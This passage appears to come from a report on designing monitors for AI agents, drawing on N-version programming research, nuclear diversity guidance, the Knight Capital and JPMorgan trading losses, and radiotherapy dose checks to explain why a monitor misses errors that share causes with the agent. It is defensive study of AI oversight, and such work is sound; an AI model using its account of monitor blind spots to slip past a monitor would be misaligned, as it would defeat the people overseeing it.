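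The critics also cited a UCLA study of flight control software, in which six teams' programs contained 82 faults before acceptance, with only one identical pair. The study did not report how often the programs failed on the same input, so the fault count does not settle the matter. The teams also worked from a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, which left them less room to differ. After acceptance, testers and inspectors found eleven more faults, including another identical pair. Identical faults therefore made up a larger share of the faults that survived testing, as the hypothesis about shared misconceptions predicts, though one pair is very little evidence.

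*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a larger study, led by NASA, of 20 programs from four universities. Kelly was one of the researchers. According to Knight and Leveson, the study ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. This is the strongest support for Knight and Leveson's result, since the programs were written using a process close to the one the critics recommended.

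Joseph objected to the definition of failure because two versions can both be wrong but give different answers, and a system that compares them will then detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system meant to keep working has failed if most of its versions fail, whatever their answers. This is convincing for an aircraft's flight controls. But Joseph's point matters where disagreement can trigger a safe response, and the 1986 paper describes a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs gave different results.

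A bank can hold an invoice in the same way. Suppose the correct amount is €4,800, the agent reads €4,300 and a second system reads €4,600. Both are wrong, but the bank can stop the payment because the amounts differ. It loses this protection if the second system sees the agent's proposal and answers only "approve" or "reject", because a mistaken approval leaves no second amount to compare.

The remaining objection was that students had written short programs. Knight and Leveson answered that the programs in the UCLA study were also small by industrial standards. They had limited their conclusion to this one application from the start, and they did not claim that N-version programming was useless. In their data, a single version failed on an average of 700 tests in a million, while a majority vote among three versions failed on about 40, a reduction by a factor of about 17. If the versions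 had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one test in a million, a reduction by a factor of more than 600.

Developers of the most critical systems cannot confirm independence by testing for longer, either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates these systems require.

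### Easy and hard inputs

In the earlier example of two complex channels, failures coincided because the same demands were hard for both. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived a formula for how often such coincident failures occur. They consider all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification and define the difficulty of an input x, θ(x), as the share of those programs that would fail on it.

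If a developer picks two of these programs at random, each fails on input x with probability θ(x), and both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall probability, one averages θ(x)² over the inputs that occur in use. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

**P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty**

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. The model already assumes that the two programmers work entirely separately, so separating them further would not reduce the second term.

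Suppose two programs read invoices for a bank. Each gets 1% of clearly printed invoices wrong and 21% of poor scans, and 5% of invoices are poor scans. Each program is then wrong on 2% of invoices overall. This is what to expect in 10,000 invoices:

| Type of invoice | Number | First program wrong | Both programs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly printed | 9,500 | 95 | 1 |
| Poor scan | 500 | 105 | 22 |
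| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 23 |

If the failures were independent, both programs would be wrong on only four invoices. In the formula, the squared mean of 0.0004 and the variance of 0.0019 add up to 0.0023. The second program is wrong on 23 of the 200 invoices that the first gets wrong, a conditional miss rate of 11.5%, compared with 2% across all invoices. More than half of the first program's errors are on poor scans, where the second program is also more likely to fail.

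If the developers eliminate both programs' errors on clearly printed invoices, each program is wrong on only 105 invoices. But both are still wrong on the same 22, so the conditional miss rate rises to 21%. The improvement nearly halves each program's error rate but barely changes the number of errors that get past both.

The same calculation works for the launch programs. Averaged over all possible pairs, when one version failed, the other also failed about 1.8% of the time, which is roughly 26 times the average failure rate of 0.07%.

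Adding more versions to a vote helps less than it would if the versions failed independently. In an example with a mean failure rate of 2 in 10,000 per version, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that five independent versions would bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion. With the variation in input difficulty that they assumed, it took seventeen. On any input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong, adding versions makes the vote more likely to fail.

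The difficulty distributions in these examples are invented because no measurements were available. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* similarly describes the model as essentially conceptual because its parameters are hard to estimate. The model explains why failures coincide, but a bank would need data on its own agent and monitor to predict how often they will.

### Making different things difficult

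The Eckhardt–Lee formula assumes that both programs come from the same population, so that what is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They let the two developers use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty for every input. The variance then becomes a covariance:

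**P(both fail) = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties**

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, negative if they tend to be easy for B, and zero if there is neither tendency. When it is negative, the two programs can fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose the second program in the bank example handles scans well but has trouble with invoices that run over several pages. Poor scans and long invoices each make up 5% of the total, and no invoice is both. Each program is wrong on 21% of the type it finds hard and on 1% of everything else. Each still has an overall error rate of 2%, but now both are wrong on only 3 invoices in 10,000, compared with 23 before and 4 if their errors were independent. The covariance is −0.0001, and the second program's conditional miss rate is 1.5%.

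It is hard to know in advance which differences in method will have this effect. Requiring different programming languages or testing methods may not change which inputs are hard. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the launch experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three languages. There were 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently, although voting still reduced failures on average. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was computing the wrong kind of circle around three points, which a programmer can do in any language.

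### The beta factor

Safety engineers often have too little data to model difficulty input by input. They use a single number instead, the beta factor, which is the probability that a failure in one channel has a common cause that also disables the others. Consider two channels that each fail once in 100 demands, with a beta factor of 10%. The shared causes account for one failure in 1,000 demands. The other 90% of each channel's failures occur independently, with probability 0.009, and coincide with probability 0.009², or 0.000081. Together:

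P(both fail) = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.00108

The two channels fail together about once in 900 demands, rather than the once in 10,000 that independence would imply. If one channel is the agent and the other its monitor, the monitor misses about 11% of the agent's failures, even though it fails on only 1% of demands overall. Nearly all of these joint failures come from the shared causes.

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites hardware data with beta factors between 0.07 and 0.4. With beta factors in that range, the two channels above would fail together between about once in 1,270 demands and once in 250. He also cites the example of a three-component system that needs at least two components to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail as often as once in 55 demands. With common causes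 included, each could fail only about once in 200.

A beta factor estimated from one generation of a system may not apply to the next. If developers remove independent failures more easily than shared ones, the shared proportion rises as the system improves. Littlewood raised this possibility but found little hard evidence either way. It could happen as in the invoice example, where removing the errors on clearly printed invoices raised the conditional miss rate from 11.5% to 21%.

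### The diversity categories in nuclear guidance

US nuclear assessors also examine how two systems differ. Under NUREG/CR-6303, a method G. G. Preckshot wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1994, they divide a reactor's protection system into blocks and judge whether the blocks are diverse enough to survive a common cause of failure. If not, they assume the blocks fail together and work out whether the plant would still be safe. The guidance names six kinds of diversity, which correspond fairly closely to differences between an agent and its monitor.

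| Kind of diversity | What assessors compare in a reactor | Counterpart in a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Companies, managers, designers and testers | Developers |
| Design | Technology and architecture, such as digital or analogue | Model, or a rule layer in place of a model |
| Software | Algorithms, program logic and programming languages | Model family, training and instructions |
| Equipment | Manufacturers and types of hardware | Hosting and data connectors |
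| Signal | Measured quantities, such as pressure or temperature | Inputs, meaning the sources it reads |
| Functional | Purpose and physical mechanism, such as control rods or boron injection | Purpose, meaning the question it answers |

The 27 launch programs had human diversity, and their programmers were free to choose different algorithms. But the programs all received the same radar data and had to make the same decision, so they had no signal or functional diversity. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on separate developers alone, but it doesn't show how well a monitor with different inputs or a different purpose would have performed.

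A bank gains human and software diversity by buying its monitor from a second vendor that uses another model family. But if both systems read the same poor scan, they may both read €4,800 as €4,300. A monitor that also reads the purchase order has a second source for the amount, so it can catch this error. A monitor with a different purpose, such as checking whether the customer has already paid for the goods, can catch a duplicate invoice that both systems would otherwise read correctly and pay twice.

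Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe this use of different inputs and principles as widespread, for example in aircraft instruments that estimate altitude in physically different ways. They also report a weaker form, in which researchers reran the launch programs on slightly altered versions of inputs that had caused failures. The second attempt failed between 0 and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. Asking a language model the same question in slightly different words could be just as unpredictable.

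Separating developers also has a drawback. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against errors in the requirements, and it used different processors instead. If a bank keeps the monitor's developers away from the team that runs the agent, those developers may never learn that one large supplier quotes its prices before tax.

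## Two trading losses and the controls that missed them

Two US financial firms had large trading losses in 2012 while monitoring was in place. The broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty automated orders. Its staff had a tool that showed the positions growing but could not stop the orders. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives over several months. A separate group at the bank checked the traders' valuations, but it relied on the traders for much of its evidence. A firm that monitors an AI agent can make either mistake, though neither of these firms was using one.

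### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, took a customer's order (the parent order) and sent it to exchanges in smaller pieces (child orders). *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the firm by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what went wrong. Knight Capital settled without admitting or denying the findings.

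The fault dated from 2003, when Knight Capital stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 its developers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. They reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, intending to delete the old code so that the flag would start the new function instead.

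A technician began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and the firm had no written procedure that required a check.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and so kept sending child orders after the parent orders were full. Another part of the firm's software had recorded that the parent orders were full, but that information never reached SMARS. SMARS turned 212 small retail orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight Capital ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

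The firm had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still held Power Peg, and new orders now activated it there also.

### The controls at Knight Capital

Knight Capital had several controls that might have limited the damage.

| Control | What it covered | Why the orders got past it |
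|---|---|---|
| Checks on incoming orders | Customers' orders before they reached SMARS | The fault arose later, inside SMARS |
| Price cap | Prices more than 9.5% away from the best quote | It did not apply to orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as these 212 did |
| Automatic e-mails | Certain rejected orders | Staff did not treat them as alerts |
| $2 million position limit | An account that collected trades the firm could not match to an open order | No automatic control enforced it |
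| PMON, the main risk monitoring tool | Positions after each trade | Staff had to spot the problem and stop SMARS themselves |

The checks on incoming orders might have done very well in a test with faulty customer orders, but they missed every error that began inside SMARS (a conditional miss rate of 100%) because they ran before the error existed. The SEC suggested a control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. Such a control could apply a rule like "never send more shares than the customer's order has left to fill". This rule is short and exact enough for a developer to attempt a proof, like the payment limit discussed earlier, and it would have caught this fault even if nobody had foreseen its cause.

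The e-mails started at about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Orders for pre-market trading had run into the same installation error, and the firm's system sent a group of staff 97 messages with the words "Power Peg disabled". The SEC concluded that a procedure for handling these messages could have prevented the loss. This is plausible, but the messages' importance is easier to see in hindsight. The SEC did not report how many such messages staff received on a normal day, and 97 more may not have stood out if staff usually received hundreds.

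When the market opened, senior staff saw on PMON that a large volume of positions was building up in the unmatched-trades account. But PMON raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate that morning. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Even if they had read the screen perfectly, SMARS would have kept running until somebody worked out how to stop it.

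One of Knight Capital's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but the firm had not built an equivalent control into its router.

Knight Capital's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales. If they grew at a steady pace, they increased by about $2.5 million a second, and the account passed its $2 million limit in less than one second. At that pace, an automatic stop at $100 million would have acted after about 40 seconds. With the same ratio of loss to position, the firm would have lost about $7 million instead of $460 million.

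The right threshold is harder to choose than it looks. The account also held positions unrelated to the fault, so a stop at $2 million might have halted the router on ordinary days and delayed thousands of customers' orders. But with losses this large, even a much higher limit would have been far better than none.

### What SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC had already adopted a rule for this kind of risk in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading venue.

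A broker must check orders before they leave the firm. Its controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold, that have an erroneous price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. Surveillance staff must also receive reports immediately after trades, but these reports do not replace the earlier checks. PMON worked only after a trade, so it could not meet the requirement to block orders.

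*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires the financial and regulatory controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. This matters most when a customer trades through the broker's connection, since a customer who could loosen the limits on its own orders would have little reason to keep them tight. SEC staff later explained one exception, summarised by the National Law Review. A broker may hand specific regulatory controls to a client only if the client is itself a broker-dealer, is better placed to apply them and is not trading for its own account.

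A broker can buy its controls from a vendor if it keeps exclusive control of them and does more than accept the vendor's assurances about how they work. *Market Access*, by the US brokers' self-regulator FINRA, reports that some firms did not do this. Some used vendors' tools without understanding them, some let a trading platform set their capital thresholds, and some were not sure what their thresholds were. A bank that buys a monitor for its AI agent could similarly end up not knowing what makes the monitor stop a payment.

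A broker can also weaken a control by letting traders dismiss it. FX News Group's *J.P. Morgan Securities to pay $750,000 to Nasdaq and FINRA* describes a later case involving a broker whose "soft blocks" held an order until somebody overrode them. For most of the period, the firm's written procedures did not cover how to handle, document or review overrides, and some erroneous orders went through. Certain price limits were also too loose to be effective. The firm later began tracking and reviewing the overrides. Besides their use in discipline, those records show how often traders override a block that has caught a real error.

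Finally, the broker must review its controls regularly, at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Before the rule took effect, Knight Capital's staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they functioned as intended and concluded that the firm complied. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. Under the firm's later review procedures, staff disagreed about whether they had to evaluate a control or only note that it existed. The chief executive's certificate for 2012 stated that the firm had "processes" to comply, which the SEC did not consider the same as having adequate controls.

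An earlier accident could have prompted a wider review. On a Monday morning in October 2011, a trading desk generated live quotes from data left in use after a weekend disaster recovery test. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons. A bank makes the same mistake if it adds only last month's error to its monitor's test set.

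The Knight Capital case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The firm paid $12 million, less than 3% of its loss on the trades, and agreed to have an independent consultant examine its controls and software development.

### The European rules for algorithmic trading

The EU's rules focus more on the people who monitor the trading. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), as adopted, requires an investment firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time whenever it is sending orders. The trader in charge of the algorithm must do this, and so must the risk management function or a separate risk control function. The monitor outside the trading desk may be an employee or an outside company, and counts as independent if it does not report to the trader and can challenge the trader when necessary.

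This definition requires organisational independence but not independent evidence. A risk officer on another floor with a different boss would meet it even if all the officer's figures came from the trader's own system.

The monitoring systems must generate alerts within five seconds of the event. A sister regulation for trading venues, available on EUR-Lex, explains that venues have a time limit because alerts should be as close to instant as technically possible to be effective. The investment firm must have a process for acting on an alert as soon as possible, which can include an orderly withdrawal from the market. It must also be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue, which the European Commission calls "kill functionality".

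At its average pace, Knight Capital would have built up positions worth about $12 million by the time of an alert at five seconds. If a person then took two minutes to understand the alert and stop the router, the positions would have reached about $308 million. The loss would probably have been around $21 million, less than a twentieth of the actual figure. Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough on its own, because SMARS would have kept sending new ones and a cancellation does not reverse completed trades.

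The regulation also requires automatic limits on price, order value and volume, and a throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until an authorised employee switches it back on. A throttle that counted child orders for each parent order would have been well suited to stopping the Power Peg fault.

Firms must also establish methods for testing an algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it. Britain kept this requirement after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority publishes the British version of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). But testing the new code might not have saved Knight Capital, because the code worked on the seven servers that had it. The firm needed someone to check what was running on the eighth server.

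### JPMorgan and the traders' valuations

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London desk held the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a collection of credit derivatives, whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. At the end of 2011 the portfolio held a net $51 billion of these contracts, according to *CFTC Files and Settles Charges Against JPMorgan Chase Bank*, a release from the US derivatives regulator reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet. Three months later the total was $157 billion, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The size of the positions led the press to call one of the traders the "London Whale".

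Every day, the traders assigned a value, or mark, to each position in the portfolio, and the office calculated its profits and losses from those marks. At the end of each month, a Valuation Control Group inside the Chief Investment Office tested the marks. On the organisation chart, this was the kind of separation a regulator would want.

Marking such contracts leaves room for judgement. Suppose dealers offer to buy a contract at 98 and sell it at 102. The midpoint is 100, but a trader can argue for any value from 98 to 102. If the bank holds $10 billion of the contract, marking it at 102 instead of 100 adds $200 million to its reported value. A tester who accepts any mark in that range would find nothing wrong, even if the trader chose the favourable end for every position in the portfolio.

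In early 2012 the traders moved their marks away from the midpoint as their losses grew. The Senate subcommittee found a spreadsheet in which one of them had tracked the difference. By 16 March, the portfolio's losses for the year were $161 million on the traders' marks and $593 million at midpoint prices, a gap of $432 million.

The SEC found in its order against JPMorgan that the control group did not effectively challenge the traders' valuations. The group started from the traders' marks and relied on their explanations when other prices differed. SEC Actions' *This Week in Securities Litigation (Week ending September 20, 2013)* (2013) reports that the SEC also found the group unequipped for the portfolio's growing size and complexity, and its testing method subjective. The SEC also blamed spreadsheet miscalculations for large valuation errors, according to Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan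 Agrees to Pay $920 Million for London Whale Loss*.

Suppose a tester finds a price of 100 where the trader has marked 102, and asks why. The trader replies that few dealers are quoting and their quotes are unrepresentative. The trader may be right, and probably knows this market better than the tester. But if the tester has no other way to check the answer, the test depends on the honesty and judgement of the person being tested.

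JPMorgan had two sources of evidence that did not depend on the London traders' explanations. The banks on the other side of the contracts calculated their own values to decide how much collateral each party owed, and the Senate subcommittee reported that the resulting disputes reached $690 million. JPMorgan's investment bank also traded some of the same instruments and valued them differently. Neither source was infallible, since a counterparty, for example, gains from a valuation in its favour.

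Market prices were a less independent check on the traders than they looked, because the traders' own sales had probably helped to move them. The CFTC, the derivatives regulator, examined three days at the end of February in which the Chief Investment Office sold about a third as much of one credit index as all other market participants traded in the whole month. The price fell substantially, which increased the value of the office's position.

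JPMorgan disclosed a $2 billion loss on 10 May 2012 and stated in the same quarterly report that its disclosure controls were effective. By then it had begun internal reviews of the valuation group. According to the SEC, senior managers learned from these reviews how poorly the group had performed. In July the bank said it had lost confidence in the traders' marks and reduced its reported first-quarter net income by $459 million. The losses on the portfolio eventually passed $6 billion. Accurate marks would have shown the size of the problem earlier, but they would not have prevented all of the losses, because most came from the positions themselves.

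The bank admitted wrongdoing and paid the SEC $200 million (Canellos, 2013, *Statement on SEC Enforcement Action Against JPMorgan*). The US authorities also charged two of the traders with fraud but dropped both cases in 2017. The control was weak whether or not the traders intended to deceive anyone, because a valuation group that accepts a trader's explanations will also accept an honest mistake.

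### A risk model that halved the reported risk

The bank also monitored the portfolio with a limit on its value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. JPMorgan used a 95% level, so losses should exceed the estimate on about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the growing portfolio pushed both the Chief Investment Office and the whole bank over their VaR limits. The bank temporarily raised its overall limit while the office prepared a new VaR model.

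The bank approved the model at the end of January. According to the Senate subcommittee, the model cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million, which brought it back under the limit without any reduction in the positions. The breach of the limit had been a correct warning, and the bank ended the breach by changing how it measured risk.

The new model contained an error. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports, from the bank's own review of the losses, that a formula in a spreadsheet had the effect of lowering VaR. The bank's review, which a management task force published in January 2013, explains the mistake. The model needed to know how much certain rates varied, and the developer meant to measure each change relative to the average of the old and new rates:

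relative change = (new rate − old rate) / ((new rate + old rate) / 2)

The spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 1.00% to 1.10%, the correct result is 0.10 / 1.05, or about 9.5%. Dividing by the sum gives 0.10 / 2.10, or about 4.8%. The sum is always twice the average, so the formula halved every change and made the rates look half as volatile as they were.

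The task force could not tell exactly how much this error had lowered VaR. The error and the fall in VaR both involved a factor of two, but the model also used a different method from its predecessor, so the task force did not attribute the whole fall to the error. When the bank returned to the old model in May, it restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter as $129 million, up from the $67 million it had reported in April.

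A separate Model Review Group had approved the new model. (Bank supervisors already expected independent validation of models, under guidance covered in the section on financial supervisors.) But the task force found that the reviewers required only limited back-testing, which compares a model's past estimates with actual profits and losses, and did not examine the submitted results closely enough. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets in which staff copied and pasted data by hand. The reviewers knew of operational problems. The task force thought they might have overlooked flaws because the Chief Investment Office was pressing for quick approval.

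Back-testing would also have become less reliable once the traders' marks did, because the daily profits and losses came from those marks. If traders record a $40 million loss as $10 million, a model that predicts losses of no more than $20 million on most days appears to have performed well. The valuation group and the risk model were separate monitors with different purposes, but a false mark could distort the results of both.

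The reviewers could have found the wrong divisor by recalculating a few of the relative changes by hand from the original rates, which requires no special knowledge of credit derivatives. They also had two models that gave $132 million and $66 million for the same portfolio. The Chief Investment Office believed that the old model overstated the risk, so it had a ready explanation for the difference. When two systems' results differ by a factor of two and the unit under review prefers the lower figure, someone outside that unit should work out why before the bank adopts the lower figure.

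### Power to stop and evidence of one's own

A monitor has to detect an error and then somebody or something has to stop it in time:

**conditional miss rate = 1 − (share of errors detected × share of detected errors stopped in time)**

PMON gave Knight Capital's staff a good chance of detecting the problem but no way to stop it. JPMorgan's valuation group could dispute a mark but rarely had the evidence to know that it should.

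The two weaknesses can produce similar results but need different fixes. In the earlier example, the bank's agent gets 200 of 10,000 payments wrong. One possible monitor detects 95% of the errors but only lists them on a screen, and employees stop a fifth of the listed payments before the money leaves. It prevents 38 wrong payments, for a conditional miss rate of 81%. Another monitor can hold any payment, but it accepts most of the agent's explanations, so it detects only 20% of the errors. It prevents 40 wrong payments, for a conditional miss rate of 80%.

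If the bank improves the first monitor until it detects every error, employees will still stop only 40 payments, whereas giving that monitor the power to hold payments will stop 190. The second monitor already holds every payment in which it finds an error, so more power would not help. It needs evidence that does not come from the agent, such as the original purchase order, and fewer of the agent's arguments. Anthropic removed the agent's messages from its Claude Code monitor's input for a similar reason.

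The first monitor would do very well on a test of detection alone, so the bank also needs to test whether the monitor can stop a wrong payment. The bank can place a known wrong payment in a realistic copy of its payment system and measure how long it takes for the payment to be held. The test should include the employees who would have to respond, and it should cover a busy period, because PMON was slowest when Knight Capital needed it most. If stopping the payment depends on one person who happens to know the limit and the right telephone number, the bank will have found that weakness without losing money.

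To check the evidence, the bank can trace each number the monitor uses back to whoever first recorded it. At JPMorgan, this would have shown that the monthly valuation test and the profits and losses used to judge the risk model both relied on numbers from the same few traders in London. The bank should also check for records that never arrive, because a surveillance system cannot flag an order that is missing from its data. The CFTC (2024) penalised JPMorgan over gaps in the order data that its trade surveillance received, and the regulator's head of enforcement told firms to test that their systems were receiving complete data directly from the exchanges.

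## A second system that checks automated radiotherapy plans

JPMorgan's valuation group started from the traders' own marks. Radiotherapy clinics avoid this weakness by having a second program calculate the radiation dose for a patient's treatment without using the first program's result. A physicist then compares the two. Researchers have measured how often this check misses actual hospital errors. A group at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston has done the same for a neural network that checks another program's outlines of patients' organs.

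A radiotherapy plan starts with a CT scan. A doctor or a program draws outlines, called contours, around the tumour and nearby healthy organs. The doctor prescribes the dose to the tumour, in grays, and the number of sessions. Software called a treatment planning system then calculates the shapes and directions of the beams and the number of monitor units, a measure of how much radiation the machine emits. It also predicts the dose throughout the treated part of the body. In intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), metal leaves move across the beam to form many small, irregular openings, so even an experienced physicist can't tell from the settings alone whether the predicted dose is right.

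### Calculating the dose twice

Clinics have used second calculations since the 1950s, according to *Monitor unit verification for Varian TrueBeam VMAT plans using Monte Carlo calculations*. Clinics test a planning system before first using it, but no set of tests covers every plan it will later produce.

Suppose, to simplify, that 100 monitor units deliver 1 gray at a reference point, and that 80% of it remains at the depth of the tumour. A dose of 2 grays to the tumour then takes 250 monitor units. If the planning system mistakenly uses 85%, it calculates only 235, and the tumour gets 1.88 grays. A second program that uses the correct 80% shows that the dose is 6% too low. But if both programs take the 85% from the same faulty measurement, both calculate 2 grays and the plan passes.

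The second program therefore needs its own algorithm, in case the first program contains a coding error, and its own data about the machine's beam. Clinics often have only the separate algorithm. *Commissioning of the Mobius3D independent dose verification system for TomoTherapy* notes that both programs generally need the same beam measurements, so the check is "not completely independent". The traditional second algorithm is also much simpler than the planning system's. It calculates the dose at a single point and works well only in uniform material, whereas a neck contains bone and air.

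Even programs that differ in both respects normally share the patient's scan, the contours and the prescription. DoseCHECK, a commercial product, takes the plan file from the planning system and calculates the dose on the same CT scan. Using the same scan makes sense because doses calculated on different scans would differ even if both programs worked perfectly. But the second program can then confirm only that the dose is right for that scan.

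The American Association of Physicists in Medicine set up Task Group 219 to write guidance on these checks. In *Report of AAPM Task Group 219 on independent calculation-based dose/MU verification*, Zhu, Stathakis and colleagues (2021) review the algorithms and recommend how to test a second program before use and how large a disagreement should prompt action. According to *What is a Medical Physicist?*, a blog post by the software vendor Radformation, the group strongly recommends against replacing the other checks on a patient's plan with recalculation.

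The group had surveyed the association's members in 2012, and the results also appear in Mechalakos, Dieterich and colleagues (2021), *Electronic charting of radiation therapy planning and treatment*. More than half of users recalculated the dose at a single point, and only 6% did so in three dimensions. For IMRT, the most common limit was a 5% difference. For a newer technique, in which the machine rotates around the patient during treatment, the most common answer was that the clinic had not specified a limit. The task group warned that practice had changed since then, but in 2012 many clinics apparently calculated a second dose without having decided how large a difference should prompt action.

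### Hospitals' own plans on a phantom

*Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans* (Kry, Glenn and colleagues, 2019) compared recalculation with measurement, which most physicists trusted more. To measure a plan, staff deliver it to a detector before the patient's first session and compare the measured dose with the planned one.

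The study used results from the Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC), a US organisation that tests hospitals before they take part in clinical trials. IROC sends each hospital a phantom, a model of a head and neck with radiation detectors inside. The hospital plans and delivers a treatment for it as it would for a patient, and the detectors show whether the dose was acceptable. The hospitals had also submitted their own pre-treatment measurements. IROC recalculated each plan with a program called Mobius3D, using its own reference data for each type of machine, so a mistake in a hospital's beam data could not carry over into the recalculation.

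The paper covers 339 phantom results, while Kry's 2018 conference presentation of the same title covered 337. Eighteen phantoms failed. The hospitals' measurements flagged one of them (6%) and the recalculation flagged 13 (72%), giving conditional miss rates of 94% and 28%. Both rates are uncertain because there were only 18 failures, and the recalculation's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 90%. Together, the two checks missed four or five of the 18, depending on whether the recalculation also caught the one that the hospital flagged.

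The recalculation raised more false alarms, so part of its advantage could have come from a stricter threshold. Kry therefore compared the methods across all thresholds. The usual measure is the probability that a check rates a randomly chosen bad plan as worse than a randomly chosen good one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Recalculation scored 0.79 and measurement 0.60. Neither method performed well for modest errors, where the phantom result was poor but did not fail.

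Why did actual measurements do so badly? Part of the answer is the way clinics compare a measured dose with a planned one. For each measured point, software searches the plan for the closest match in position and dose:

γ = smallest value of √( (distance / 3 mm)² + (dose difference / 3%)² )

The point passes if γ is at most 1. Near the edge of a beam, where the dose might change by 5% per millimetre, a measured dose that is 5% too low has an exact match 1 mm away, so its γ is at most 0.33 and it passes. The study counted a hospital's check as passed if more than 90% of points passed, or if at least one single-point measurement was within 3%.

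Sun Nuclear, a company that makes measuring devices, objected to the study in *Addressing Misconceptions on IMRT Quality Assurance* (2021), which calls these criteria outdated and argues that the company's devices detect such errors at stricter settings. The paper also points out that the study left out measurements that failed only under stricter criteria, which may have removed some of the errors that measurement did reveal. The second objection is fair. As for the first, Kry and his colleagues measured the check as hospitals used it, and stricter settings can't protect patients at hospitals that don't use them. An earlier IROC study, *Institutional patient specific IMRT QA does not predict unacceptable plan delivery*, covered 855 irradiations and found that the hospitals' checks detected between 2% and 18% of failures, depending on how the researchers interpreted the results.

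The phantom test also suited recalculation, because IROC had found that most errors in IMRT delivery involved the planning system's dose calculation, which a second calculation repeats. Kry and colleagues acknowledge that their method could not detect errors in the machine's output or delivery. Sun Nuclear describes a head and neck patient who died after the leaf positions failed to transfer to the machine, which then treated the patient with open beams. A recalculation from the original plan would have passed. The 28% miss rate therefore applies to the errors that hospitals make with a phantom, and a clinic whose errors mostly arise in file transfer should expect a much higher rate.

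### Stricter limits with a better second program

The 5% limit that many clinics reported in 2012 lets some real errors through. If the wrong value in the planning system in the earlier example had been 83% instead of 85%, the tumour would have received 3.6% too little radiation and the plan would have passed. A stricter limit would catch this error, but it would also flag many good plans if the second program is inaccurate.

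Hoffmann (2025), in *Independent secondary dose calculation for patient-specific quality assurance*, measured how strict the limit could be while requiring physicists to investigate fewer than 10% of plans. With Mobius3D, the limit was a dose difference of 4.5%. A program that used Monte Carlo simulation, which follows large numbers of simulated particles through the body, allowed a limit of 1.5% with generic beam data and 1% with a customised beam model. The Monte Carlo program would flag the 3.6% error at either limit.

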